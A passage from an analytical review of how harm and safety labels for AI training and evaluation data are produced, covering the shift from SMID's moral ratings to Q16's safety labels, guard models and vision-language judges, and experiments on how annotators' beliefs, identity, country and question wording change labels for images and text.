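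Xiang and colleagues also found that, for sexual prompts, steering away from "sexual content" alone cut the rate of harmful outputs from 67.2% to 3.2%, but steering away from every category at once cut it only to 48.8%. The directions for different harms partly cancel out, so a taxonomy that covers more harms can give less protection against each of them.

### How "immoral" became "unsafe"

SMID's moral scale is about the act or thing in a photograph. Question 16 is about the effect on a viewer, and a content policy is about what a company should produce or display. The answers often agree, since a picture of a brutal assault shows something immoral, upsets people and breaks most policies. They differ for the Abu Ghraib photograph, because the soldiers' conduct was plainly immoral but a newspaper could be right to print the evidence. A picture of someone cutting themselves would break almost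 any policy, although many people would think that person needs help and deserves no blame. A picture of a man jumping a queue shows mildly bad behaviour but is safe.

Researchers have nevertheless applied Q16's outputs to different questions. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on 11 categories from OpenAI's DALL-E content policy. To decide which categories Q16 should be able to detect, they looked up what "morally negative" meant in the SMID paper, found concepts such as harm, inequality and degradation, and matched these to the categories. They concluded that Q16 covers nine of the 11, including political content and public and personal health, but not sexual content or spam.

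Later papers also describe these datasets in new terms. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes SMID as a set of images annotated on "various safety dimensions", although none of its eight scales is about safety. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses I2P to test the removal of nudity and calls it an "NSFW" (not safe for work) benchmark, though I2P also covers violence and other subjects.

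| Work | Word for a bad picture | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crone and colleagues, 2018 (SMID) | Immoral or blameworthy | 2,716 annotators |
| Schramowski and colleagues, 2022 (Q16) | Inappropriate | CLIP, tuned on SMID's average ratings |
| Schramowski and colleagues, 2022 (I2P) | Inappropriate | Three detectors, including Q16 |
| Qu and colleagues, 2024 | Unsafe | Three annotators, whose labels serve to test Q16 and other classifiers |
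| Xiang and colleagues, 2026 | Harmful | Q16 or NudeNet |

Each step was a reasonable shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that SMID is a proxy for inappropriateness and that a purpose-built dataset would be better. But someone who reads in 2026 that a model has a harmful rate of 10.2% is unlikely to guess that part of the figure comes from a question about blame.

The results of *UnsafeBench* suggest how much the shortcuts hurt performance. Q16's F1 score was 0.784 for shocking pictures but only 0.475 for harassment and 0.483 for self-harm. It makes sense that a classifier sensitive to unpleasant sights would do best on the category defined by shock. Q16 scored 0.533 on hateful pictures, still higher than any other classifier in the test.

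Some of these errors come from the kind of picture rather than the question. SMID contains only photographs, because cartoons weren't useful for the psychology research it was made for, whereas many AI-generated pictures look like paintings. Q16's score for hate was 0.641 on images from the web and 0.336 on AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues also made oil-painting versions of 17 unsafe photographs and found that Q16 and two other classifiers generally did worse as the style got stronger. But Q16 scored higher on AI-generated shocking pictures than on real ones, so style can't be the only factor.

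### Labels from other sources

NudeNet, an open-source tool from 2019, uses labels that name exposed body parts. These labels are much closer to plain description than "inappropriate" is. Users set the standard themselves by choosing which body parts count and how high the confidence score must be.

For their paper on Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet to count pictures with exposed genitals. They prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" preceded by the adjective for each of 50 countries, and generated 100 pictures per country. More than 75% of the pictures for "Japanese body" showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A descriptive label helps here because readers can accept the finding whatever they think of nudity.

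Qu and colleagues produced their own labels. They searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, with 158 unsafe keywords, some suggested by a language model. Two authors then labelled each of 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, following the definitions in OpenAI's policy, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. They did the work themselves to avoid exposing others to disturbing images.

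Agreement among the three annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, which is low for colleagues on the same project who worked from the same written policy. Strangers might well have agreed less. The team dropped 2,786 pictures it couldn't judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe. The remaining labels are usable, but a classifier that disagrees with them about a doubtful picture isn't necessarily wrong.

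LlavaGuard is a guard model that reads a written policy along with the picture. Schramowski and Kersting, two of Q16's three creators, also worked on it. Helff and colleagues used SMID's photographs as the foundation of its training data but dropped the moral ratings. Human annotators relabelled the photographs under a new taxonomy of nine categories, including animal cruelty, and graded each one on a four-level scale from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". LlavaGuard's labels are therefore at least judgments about safety.

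The dataset inherits SMID's selection of subjects. Most of the photographs showed violence or hate, almost none showed sexual content, and only a few showed self-harm or cruelty to animals. The team added pictures from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. As with the prompts in BeaverTails, the people who chose the images influenced the dataset, even though other people judged the images.

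LlavaGuard also learns to explain its verdicts, using training explanations that a model wrote after being given the label, the category and the relevant guidelines. Helff and colleagues used a model because explanations written by people are slow to collect, and they gave it this guidance because a model without it often failed to follow the policy. Each explanation is a plausible justification for the label, but it may not be the annotator's reason for choosing it.

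### Language models as judges of pictures

Newer work often doesn't use human annotators to label individual items. For *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) had language models write pairs of prompts that were alike except that one contained an unwanted concept, such as nudity. They labelled that prompt unsafe and the other safe, then trained a small classifier on the pairs to screen prompts before an image is generated. The classifier caught more than 99% of the nudity prompts in a large test, but also flagged 7% to 11% of ordinary captions, depending on the text encoder.

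Other teams use a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, to classify the finished picture. Such a model applies its own standard of what is unsafe. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 was 0.61. Adding OpenAI's definitions to the prompt raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of unsafe pictures raised it to 0.71.

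*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines the old approach with the new one. It uses the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores from each of seven I2P categories, so SMID's annotators still have some influence on the test prompts. Qwen3-VL, a Chinese vision-language model, then labels each picture "safe", "partial", "full" (a clear violation) or "not relevant". The safety rate is the share of pictures labelled "safe" or "partial".

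Kil and colleagues introduced the "not relevant" label because older classifiers can make a failed method look successful. For example, if a method damages a generator so badly that it produces only noise, NudeNet finds no naked body. They also complain, with examples, that NudeNet flags people in swimwear.

They scored the same pictures with both Q16 and Qwen3-VL, and the results depended heavily on which model was the judge. Qwen3-VL gave their method an average safety rate of 69% across the six categories other than sexual content, against 50% for SAFREE, an earlier method. Q16 flagged 31% of their method's pictures and 28% of SAFREE's, so SAFREE did slightly better by that measure.

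Q16 and Qwen3-VL disagree most about self-harm. With Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, Q16 flagged only 13% of the pictures, the lowest share of any method. Qwen3-VL gave the same pictures a safety rate of 5%, also the lowest of any method. Both results could be right, because under the self-harm instructions a picture with no people and no sign of self-harm is "not relevant" and isn't counted as safe. Many of the other 95% may therefore be harmless pictures of something else. A method that produces a picture of a bowl of fruit from a disturbing prompt does well with Q16 and badly with Qwen3-VL. Kil and colleagues caution that a change in ranking doesn't show which judge is correct.

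They also compared Qwen3-VL with 20 people, using 328 pictures that at least three of them had labelled. The model matched the majority's label on 62% of the pictures, or 83% if "safe" and "partial" count as the same answer. It caught 32 of the 34 pictures that the majority considered clear violations. But it labelled 85 pictures as clear violations, and the majority disagreed with well over half of those labels. The 20 people had read a short version of the model's instructions, so these figures measure agreement about how to apply the instructions. They don't show whether people would have chosen the same labels without them.

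The label depends a good deal on the instructions. The violence instructions list stabbing and blood on the ground as signs of a clear violation, while the illegal activity instructions give lawful hunting as an example of a safe picture. Qwen3-VL would probably label the slaughtered sheep a clear violation under the violence instructions and safe under the illegal activity instructions.

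## Experiments on how the annotator and the question change the label

The datasets described so far differ in their annotators, instructions and content, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the labels. A cleaner test uses the same items and varies only the annotators or the question. Both changes affect the labels, and changing the question sometimes has a larger effect than changing the annotators. Traits such as race and gender poorly predict how an individual annotator will answer.

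### Beliefs, politics and race

In the larger of two experiments in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 American online workers rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African-American English, and five were prejudiced against Black people without using slurs, such as "Where is white history month?" The workers then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including empathy, traditional values and support for free speech even when it offends.

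Participants' beliefs strongly predicted how they rated the five prejudiced posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist (r = −0.57), as did more conservative participants (r = −0.44). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between people in these ratings, and conservatism for about a fifth. Participants' race mattered much less. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for White participants, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

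The correlation with racist beliefs is a little less informative than it looks. The scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will see less racism in a complaint about white history month. The scale and the rating may therefore measure much the same opinion. Even so, the correlation remains a problem for a team that recruits annotators without asking their opinions.

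The correlations varied with the type of post. Conservatives found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17), as did people with traditional values (0.25). For the posts in African-American English, the largest correlation was 0.09, and Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. Only about 80 participants were Black, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

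The smaller experiment was closer to ordinary dataset work. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received two ratings from White conservatives, two from White liberals and two from Black participants. Ratings were less strongly associated with beliefs, perhaps partly because participants answered one question per attitude instead of a full scale. Conservatives did rate posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist this time. Both experiments included only Americans and tested only for prejudice against Black people.

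### Annotators from the groups that comments mention

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are the best judges of toxicity aimed at their own group. They had three pools of young American adults label the same 25,500 news comments, two thirds of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

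The average differences were small. The table gives odds ratios, where the odds of a label are the chance of applying it divided by the chance of not applying it. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely than the other pool to apply the label.

| Label | Control pool against LGBTQ pool | Control pool against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
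| Identity attack | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

If the LGBTQ pool called comments toxic 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean the control pool did so about 19.3% of the time. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even a difference this small is statistically significant. The odds ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools' average threat ratings differed by a full point on only about 0.5% of comments.

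These averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ annotators called it toxic, but nobody in the control pool did. Another comment expressed fear for the writer's gay relatives. Four of the five control annotators called it toxic, and no LGBTQ annotator did. The control annotators seem to have reacted to the topic rather than to what the comment meant. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the widest gaps, so they aren't typical.

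The 12% probably overstates the effect of identity, because an average of five ratings is noisy. If ratings of a disputed comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two groups of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over a tenth of the time. Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with wide gaps mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. This is fair evidence that the topic matters, though 71% isn't far above the two thirds of all comments in the set that mention one.

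Two features of the hiring may have reduced the differences. All the annotators were between 18 and 35, and the recruiting company chose those who scored highest on a 50-question test about toxicity. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still favoured people who applied the definitions in the same way.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) covers posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jewish people and women, chosen partly because the crowdwork platform Prolific had enough annotators from each. But belonging to the group under discussion can't explain every difference between annotators. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of generated images, women and non-White annotators differed from other annotators by almost the same amount after the researchers excluded images about gender or race.

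### Experts and a diverse crowd

The evidence on chatbots comes mainly from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming to balance the pool by race and age, and had each of them label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 annotators for careless work, the researchers had labels from 104 people for each conversation, while most datasets have labels from three to five.

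The widest reported gap is between this crowd and the in-house experts who write annotators' guidelines. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Some of this may be due to the majority rule. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", so labeling a conversation "unsafe" when at least a third of its annotators did would have made many more labels match the experts', but would also have created some new disagreements. The experts aren't necessarily right. They know the company's policy better, but the crowd is closer to the people who use chatbots.

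Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less here. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets that record annotators' demographics and found the weakest link between demographics and ratings in DICES. The DICES annotators disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24, but race, gender, age and education explained little of the disagreement. However, the comparison rests on only 123 people, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conversations is small and the demographic categories are broad.

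*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has a much larger pool of 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. It links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so researchers can recalculate the results for whichever population interests them. PRISM collects feedback on language models' answers to controversial questions rather than safety labels, but its recruitment method would suit a safety dataset well.

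### Countries and individuals

The best evidence on differences between countries comes from Davani, Díaz and colleagues' *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and had each rate 40 items, mostly comments from Jigsaw's datasets, on a five-point scale of offensiveness. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment.

Participants from Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19 on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 4. Participants from Oceania and from the region that includes China gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them. That fits Röttger and colleagues' British experiment on hate speech, in which a one-sentence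 definition did not make annotators more consistent.

Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, about 11 times as much as country (2.9%) and region (another 0.7%) combined.

Moral values accounted for a little of the individual variation. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including "care", which covers avoiding harm to others. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a small but reliable effect. All the participants were fluent in English and read the comments in English, so they may differ from most people in Egypt or Vietnam. The Chinese participants were unusually lenient, and more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, but the regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

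### Why a reliable difference can predict little

A difference between groups can be very unlikely to be due to chance and still be almost useless for predicting one person's answer. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B rate the picture of the slaughtered sheep from 1 to 5. Group A averages 3.2 and group B averages 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The gap of 0.4 is roughly nine times its standard error of about 0.045, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

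Now try to guess one person's rating. If we don't know the person's group, the best guess is 3.0, and the typical error is about 1.02 points. If we do know it, we guess 3.2 or 2.8, and the typical error falls to 1.00. Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall average, so group membership explains

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4% of the variation, close to the combined figure for country and region in the study by Davani and colleagues. A person from group A would rate the picture higher than a person from group B only about 60% of the time, ignoring ties.

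In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds in real data. They combined DICES with four datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, totaling 2,614 annotators and about 147,000 ratings. They then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict how a particular annotator would rate a given text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

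When the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat. The annotator's ID number helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Demographics seemed to help at first because many annotators had a combination of traits that nobody else in their dataset shared, so a model could use the traits to identify the individual. The gains were largest for these annotators, and there was no consistent gain for those with common profiles. The model had apparently learned that a particular annotator was strict rather than that people like her tend to be strict.

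This is strong evidence against simulating a diverse panel by telling a language model to answer as, say, a 42-year-old Hispanic woman with a degree. Orlikowski and colleagues ran each main setup 30 times, so they would probably have noticed even a small gain. The finding is weaker evidence against recruiting diverse people. The four traits tested (race, age, gender and education) leave out politics and attitudes towards racism, which predicted ratings best in *Annotators with Attitudes*. For the safety task, the model had only 86 annotators from whom to learn how the traits affect ratings. All the annotators were in the United States. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics helped more than IDs.

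*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) models annotators in two datasets that also record their political ideology and sexuality, so it should be a fairer test of what an annotator's profile can predict.

### Reporting facts or judging violations

Balagopalan and colleagues varied the question instead of the annotators in their rulebook experiment. They used four rulebooks with 2,000 items each, and 20 online workers labelled every item under each version of the question. In the factual version, workers answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was "yes". In the rule version, workers judged directly whether there was a violation.

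The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the factual version for meals and dogs, but less than 8 points higher for clothing and online comments. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals (63% of the meals that people disagreed about most), but for only 3.5% of individual comments. Comments are the closest of the four to safety data, so the effect on safety labels may be fairly modest.

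Some of the gap may arise because three questions give people three chances to say "yes". Someone who wrongly says "yes" to each question 5% of the time will report violations in about 14% of harmless items. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the factual version. But in the rule version they reported features as reasons for their verdict, which may have led them to report fewer.

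Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The gap remained when they told people in the factual version that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be wholesome. It made no difference whether the question asked about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether people listed the features before or after giving a verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could hurt someone. This is plausible, but the rules were invented and nobody in the experiment faced punishment.

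They then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts on new items. Training on factual labels instead of direct verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model to labels from direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5 points, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1 points, although the results for comments varied a good deal between runs. These comparisons treat the direct verdict as the right answer, and a team that wants a strict reading of the facts could reasonably prefer factual labels.

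Safety datasets often combine several questions in the same way. In DICES, a "yes" to any of 16 questions counted as "unsafe". Most of those questions already ask for a judgment about harm or policy, so the reluctance to condemn should affect them too. But more questions still give annotators more chances to say "yes", so an occasional careless answer can matter more with 16 questions than it did with three.

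### Telling annotators about dialect

Instructions can also supply information that annotators lack. Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweets. A second also saw the dialect that software had detected in each tweet, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. Each tweet received five answers from each group.

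| Tweets in African-American English | "Offensive to anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| With dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| With author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings for "offensive to anyone", but only information about race did so for "offensive to you". The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Among people who saw only the tweet, the share who said "yes" was 15.6 percentage points lower for "offensive to you" than for "offensive to anyone". A dataset that records tweets only as "offensive" doesn't show which question the annotators answered.

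Three quarters of the annotators were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so a lower rating isn't necessarily a better one. Still, many of the annotators had probably misread the dialect, and one line of information can easily fix that. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, by comparison, the annotator's race made no significant difference to ratings of the same dialect.

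### When a balanced pool is worth the money

Recruitment matters most for items near the threshold. In the example of the sheep picture, suppose the team averages the ratings and calls the picture unsafe at 3 or above. The chance of an "unsafe" label then depends on both the group and the number of annotators. (The figures treat ratings as continuous.)

| Annotators for the picture | All from group A | All from group B |
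|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 30 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

With three annotators, the label depends heavily on chance. With 100, each group's label is almost certain, but the two groups' labels are opposite. Adding annotators therefore makes a label more repeatable without making it more representative. A team that collects 100 ratings per picture from group A alone measures only group A's judgment, though very precisely.

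The choice of pool matters even when there are only three annotators per item. A classifier learns from thousands of items, so random errors partly cancel out, while a consistent difference between groups remains. A classifier trained on group A's labels will therefore tend to be stricter about pictures like this one, even if many of the individual labels are wrong.

A balanced pool is therefore worth the money when a team wants to know what people think and many of its items are contested. The evidence suggests balancing the pool by politics and relevant beliefs as well as by race and gender, although some annotators will reasonably object to questions about their opinions. For comments that mention a particular group, Goyal and colleagues recommend checking the labels with annotators from that group. This costs much less than recruiting a special pool for the whole dataset, and it should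 catch mistakes like the one about the gay relatives.

When the aim is to apply a written policy, clearer instructions will usually help more than changing who the annotators are. In the British experiment on hate speech, detailed guidelines changed the labels by far more than the largest average difference between Goyal and colleagues' three pools. A diverse crowd that hasn't seen a policy can't be expected to apply it as an expert would, which may explain part of the 34% disagreement in DICES. More annotators per item help most when the rule is clear but people are careless, or when the team wants to measure how divided opinion is.

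Whichever pool a team chooses, it should keep each annotator's ratings under an anonymous ID. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given these IDs were better at predicting how opinion splits on contested texts. Keeping the ratings also lets later users change the threshold for a label. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* counts any toxicity rating above zero as "toxic" in its experiments, so the lowest nonzero rating is treated the same as the highest.

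## Disagreement over harmful images between groups and cultures

People disagree about harmful images roughly as much as about harmful text. Rastogi and colleagues report an agreement of 0.24 for DIVE, their dataset of AI-generated images, the same as for the chatbot conversations in DICES. DIVE also records each annotator's age, gender and ethnicity, so it can show which groups see more harm. It is much less informative about culture, because all its annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

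### Which groups saw more harm

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe images. Rastogi and colleagues chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs, of which 450 concern bias, 300 sexually explicit imagery and 250 violence. The 637 annotators belonged to 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings, roughly one from each group.

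Annotators rated how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful other people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Average rating | Men | Women | White annotators | Black annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the annotator | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harm to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The researchers then compared ratings from annotators who matched on the other traits and had rated images on the same topic. When annotators rated harm to themselves, a woman's rating exceeded a man's with a probability of 0.55, and a Black annotator's exceeded a White annotator's with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When they rated harm to others, the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.53. Age hardly mattered, with a probability of 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups. All these differences are statistically significant but small.

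The wording of the question affected ratings about as much as the choice of annotator. Asking about other people raised the average rating by about 0.3, more than the gap between men and women but less than the gap between Black and White annotators. The gaps may have narrowed because all the annotators were trying to imagine the same public. But *Just a strange pic* points out that the annotators weren't told who the "others" were, and they may have pictured anything from the general public to one particular community.

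### How far a group shares a view

A group can give high ratings on average without its members agreeing about which images are harmful. To test for a shared view, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Black annotators aged 18 to 27 had the highest index, about 1.39, with agreement of 0.326 among themselves and 0.235 with everyone else. The index was 1.29 for Black annotators aged 28 to 43 and 1.12 for Black annotators as a whole. Black annotators as a whole didn't agree unusually well among themselves, so their index was above 1 mainly because they agreed less with outsiders than most groups did. Only these three results remained significant after the researchers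 corrected for the number of groups tested.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that narrow groups share perspectives that broad categories hide. That seems right for younger Black annotators, but five of the 15 groups defined by age and ethnicity had an index below 1, meaning that their members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. East Asian and Latinx annotators aged 44 and over had an index of only 0.83. Recruitment may explain part of this, because the "East Asian" groups also included people listed as Middle Eastern, and there is no particular reason to expect people of Korean and Lebanese descent to view an image the same way.

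Even the most cohesive group had an internal agreement of only 0.33. A single label meant to represent what young Black annotators think of an image would usually obscure a range of opinions.

The researchers also estimated how often the choice of group would change a label. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each pair from one group and five from everybody else, and compared each average with a threshold. Of the 450 bias pairs, panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panel passed. These figures may be slightly too high. A pair has only about six ratings from Black annotators, so every draw of five produces nearly the same panel, and repeated draws would not average out a chance cluster of strict annotators.

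A group's average ratings don't always predict whether it will find a particular image more harmful than other groups do. Black annotators gave higher harm ratings overall. But *Just a strange pic*, which analyses the same ratings, describes a pair involving a racial slur against Black people where every Black annotator rated the image safe and every other annotator rated it unsafe. A majority vote would have overruled the Black annotators, and so would a rule that flags whatever any group finds harmful. This is one pair out of 1,000, but it is a good reason to keep the individual ratings.

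### Policy-trained annotators and guard models

Five annotators trained in safety policy had already labelled each pair for the original challenge. Rastogi and colleagues compared the annotators' majority labels with those of two guard models, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. The policy annotators flagged 24% of pairs as unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%, but the three often flagged different pairs. All three flagged 88 of the same pairs, compared with about 20 expected by chance and about 240 if their flags had overlapped as much as possible.

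| Type of pair | Number | All three said unsafe | All three said safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 16 (4%) | 307 (68%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 51 (17%) | 115 (38%) |
| Violent | 250 | 21 (8%) | 87 (35%) |

Measured against the diverse pool's most common rating, both the policy annotators and the guard models missed bias more often than other kinds of harm. This makes sense because stereotypes are often invisible in the image alone. One prompt asked for a group of typical scientists, and an otherwise harmless picture of four White men in lab coats becomes biased as an answer to that request.

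However, the comparison can't show how often policy annotators miss bias in ordinary work, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to disputed pairs. These were pairs that the policy annotators had disagreed about, or had rated safe although the person who submitted them considered them unsafe. Pairs that all five policy annotators had called unsafe make up 44% of the original challenge's pairs but only 5.5% of those in DIVE. The reference was also fairly strict, since it used the higher of each annotator's two ratings.

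*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that the policy annotators passed some images that the diverse pool considered unsafe. It puts the share at about a quarter, but the wording leaves unclear whether this is a quarter of all images or of those the pool considered unsafe. In DICES, by contrast, the experts were stricter than the crowd. The 2024 paper suggests that the medium may matter, since a text that mentions an Asian man leaves no doubt about who is meant, while viewers of a picture may disagree about the man's ethnicity. That is possible, but the way the pairs were selected could explain the reversal on its own. Of the chosen pairs, 76% had been flagged by at most two of the five policy annotators, so the diverse pool had far more room to be stricter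 than to be more lenient.

Nobody recorded the policy annotators' demographics, so it is also unclear whether the gap comes from the policy or from the people applying it. A policy with a narrow definition of bias could produce the same pattern as a team with few Black members. The remedy would be to rewrite the policy in the first case and to recruit other annotators in the second.

### The reasons annotators gave

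The DIVE annotators could explain their ratings, and *Just a strange pic* analyses the 5,372 comments they left. A third of the annotators never commented, and 14% commented on more than 20 images each, so the comments overrepresent the views of frequent commenters. They still show that people can give the same rating for very different reasons.

Many comments were about how well the generator had drawn something. Annotators called distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another found a picture with a similar flaw harmless. One violent prompt was for a cow with several legs in a meat-packing plant. An annotator might consider the result harmful because of the slaughter, because of the extra legs, or not at all, and we couldn't tell which from the rating alone. A classifier trained on such ratings could learn to treat bad drawing as a sign of danger.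 The labels may also become less useful over time, because newer generators make fewer of these mistakes.

Others were reacting to the prompt, or to the difference between the prompt and the image. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, "violent" was by far the most common reason for concern. Several annotators said that the paint looked like blood, and one noted that only the prompt made it clear that it wasn't. In other cases, annotators considered the prompt racist and the picture harmless. They had instructions to concentrate on the image, but many evidently judged both. An image classifier that isn't given the prompt can't learn to distinguish objections to the prompt from objections to the image.

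*Just a strange pic* also argues that guidelines influence which images people flag and how they justify it. This is plausible, and the experiments on text annotation support it, but the study is weak evidence because all its annotators had the same instructions. It does show that annotators went beyond those instructions. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify moral language, found none in the instructions but some in 24.4% of the comments. Comments about equality, purity (a moral value connected with disgust) or preventing harm tended to accompany higher harm ratings. Those about purity or preventing harm also accompanied more disagreement. The difference between the ratings for "you" and "others" is more direct evidence that the task influences ratings, because the same people looked at the same images.

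### When an image means something else elsewhere

Most of the recent research on culture and harmful images deals with people who miss an image's meaning, rather than people who understand it and judge it by another standard. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest at a celebration in Japan who gives the hosts a plate decorated with four koi. The Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death, so the gift is offensive, while a plate with three koi would be fine. Most people who don't know the association would miss the meaning and see nothing wrong, although they might well agree that wishing death on one's hosts is rude.

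Yerukola and colleagues built NormViz-Bench, a benchmark of 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in a pair differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as the number of fish. Three annotators from the country concerned judged whether each image showed something appropriate, inappropriate or neutral there. People from the culture gave the labels, but models largely determined what they could judge. GPT-4o extracted the norms from earlier text benchmarks and discarded those that would be hard to show in a picture, and image generators produced about 93% of the images.

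The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators reached no majority. This makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but the benchmark therefore can't show how much people in Japan or Kenya disagree among themselves. It also can't show how two countries differ over the same image, because annotators judged each image only for their own country.

The best of the 21 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled both images correctly in 25.3% of pairs, compared with about 11% for guessing. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score from 22.7% to 45.3%, so part of the difficulty was recognising the relevant detail. Even with the descriptions, the models still got most pairs wrong, presumably because they hadn't learned the norm or couldn't apply it. These scores are only loosely related to safety. For example, standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice is bad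 manners in some countries, but few people would want an image generator to refuse to draw it.

### Asking a model to play the local

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm more directly, with 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary to most people but have a harmful meaning in one of six regions. Another 2,648 prompts, whose harm is obvious without local knowledge, serve as controls. Each culture-specific prompt is based on a symbol, gesture or practice documented by at least two independent sources. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked these elements, and native speakers later confirmed that the finished prompts were harmful in their region.

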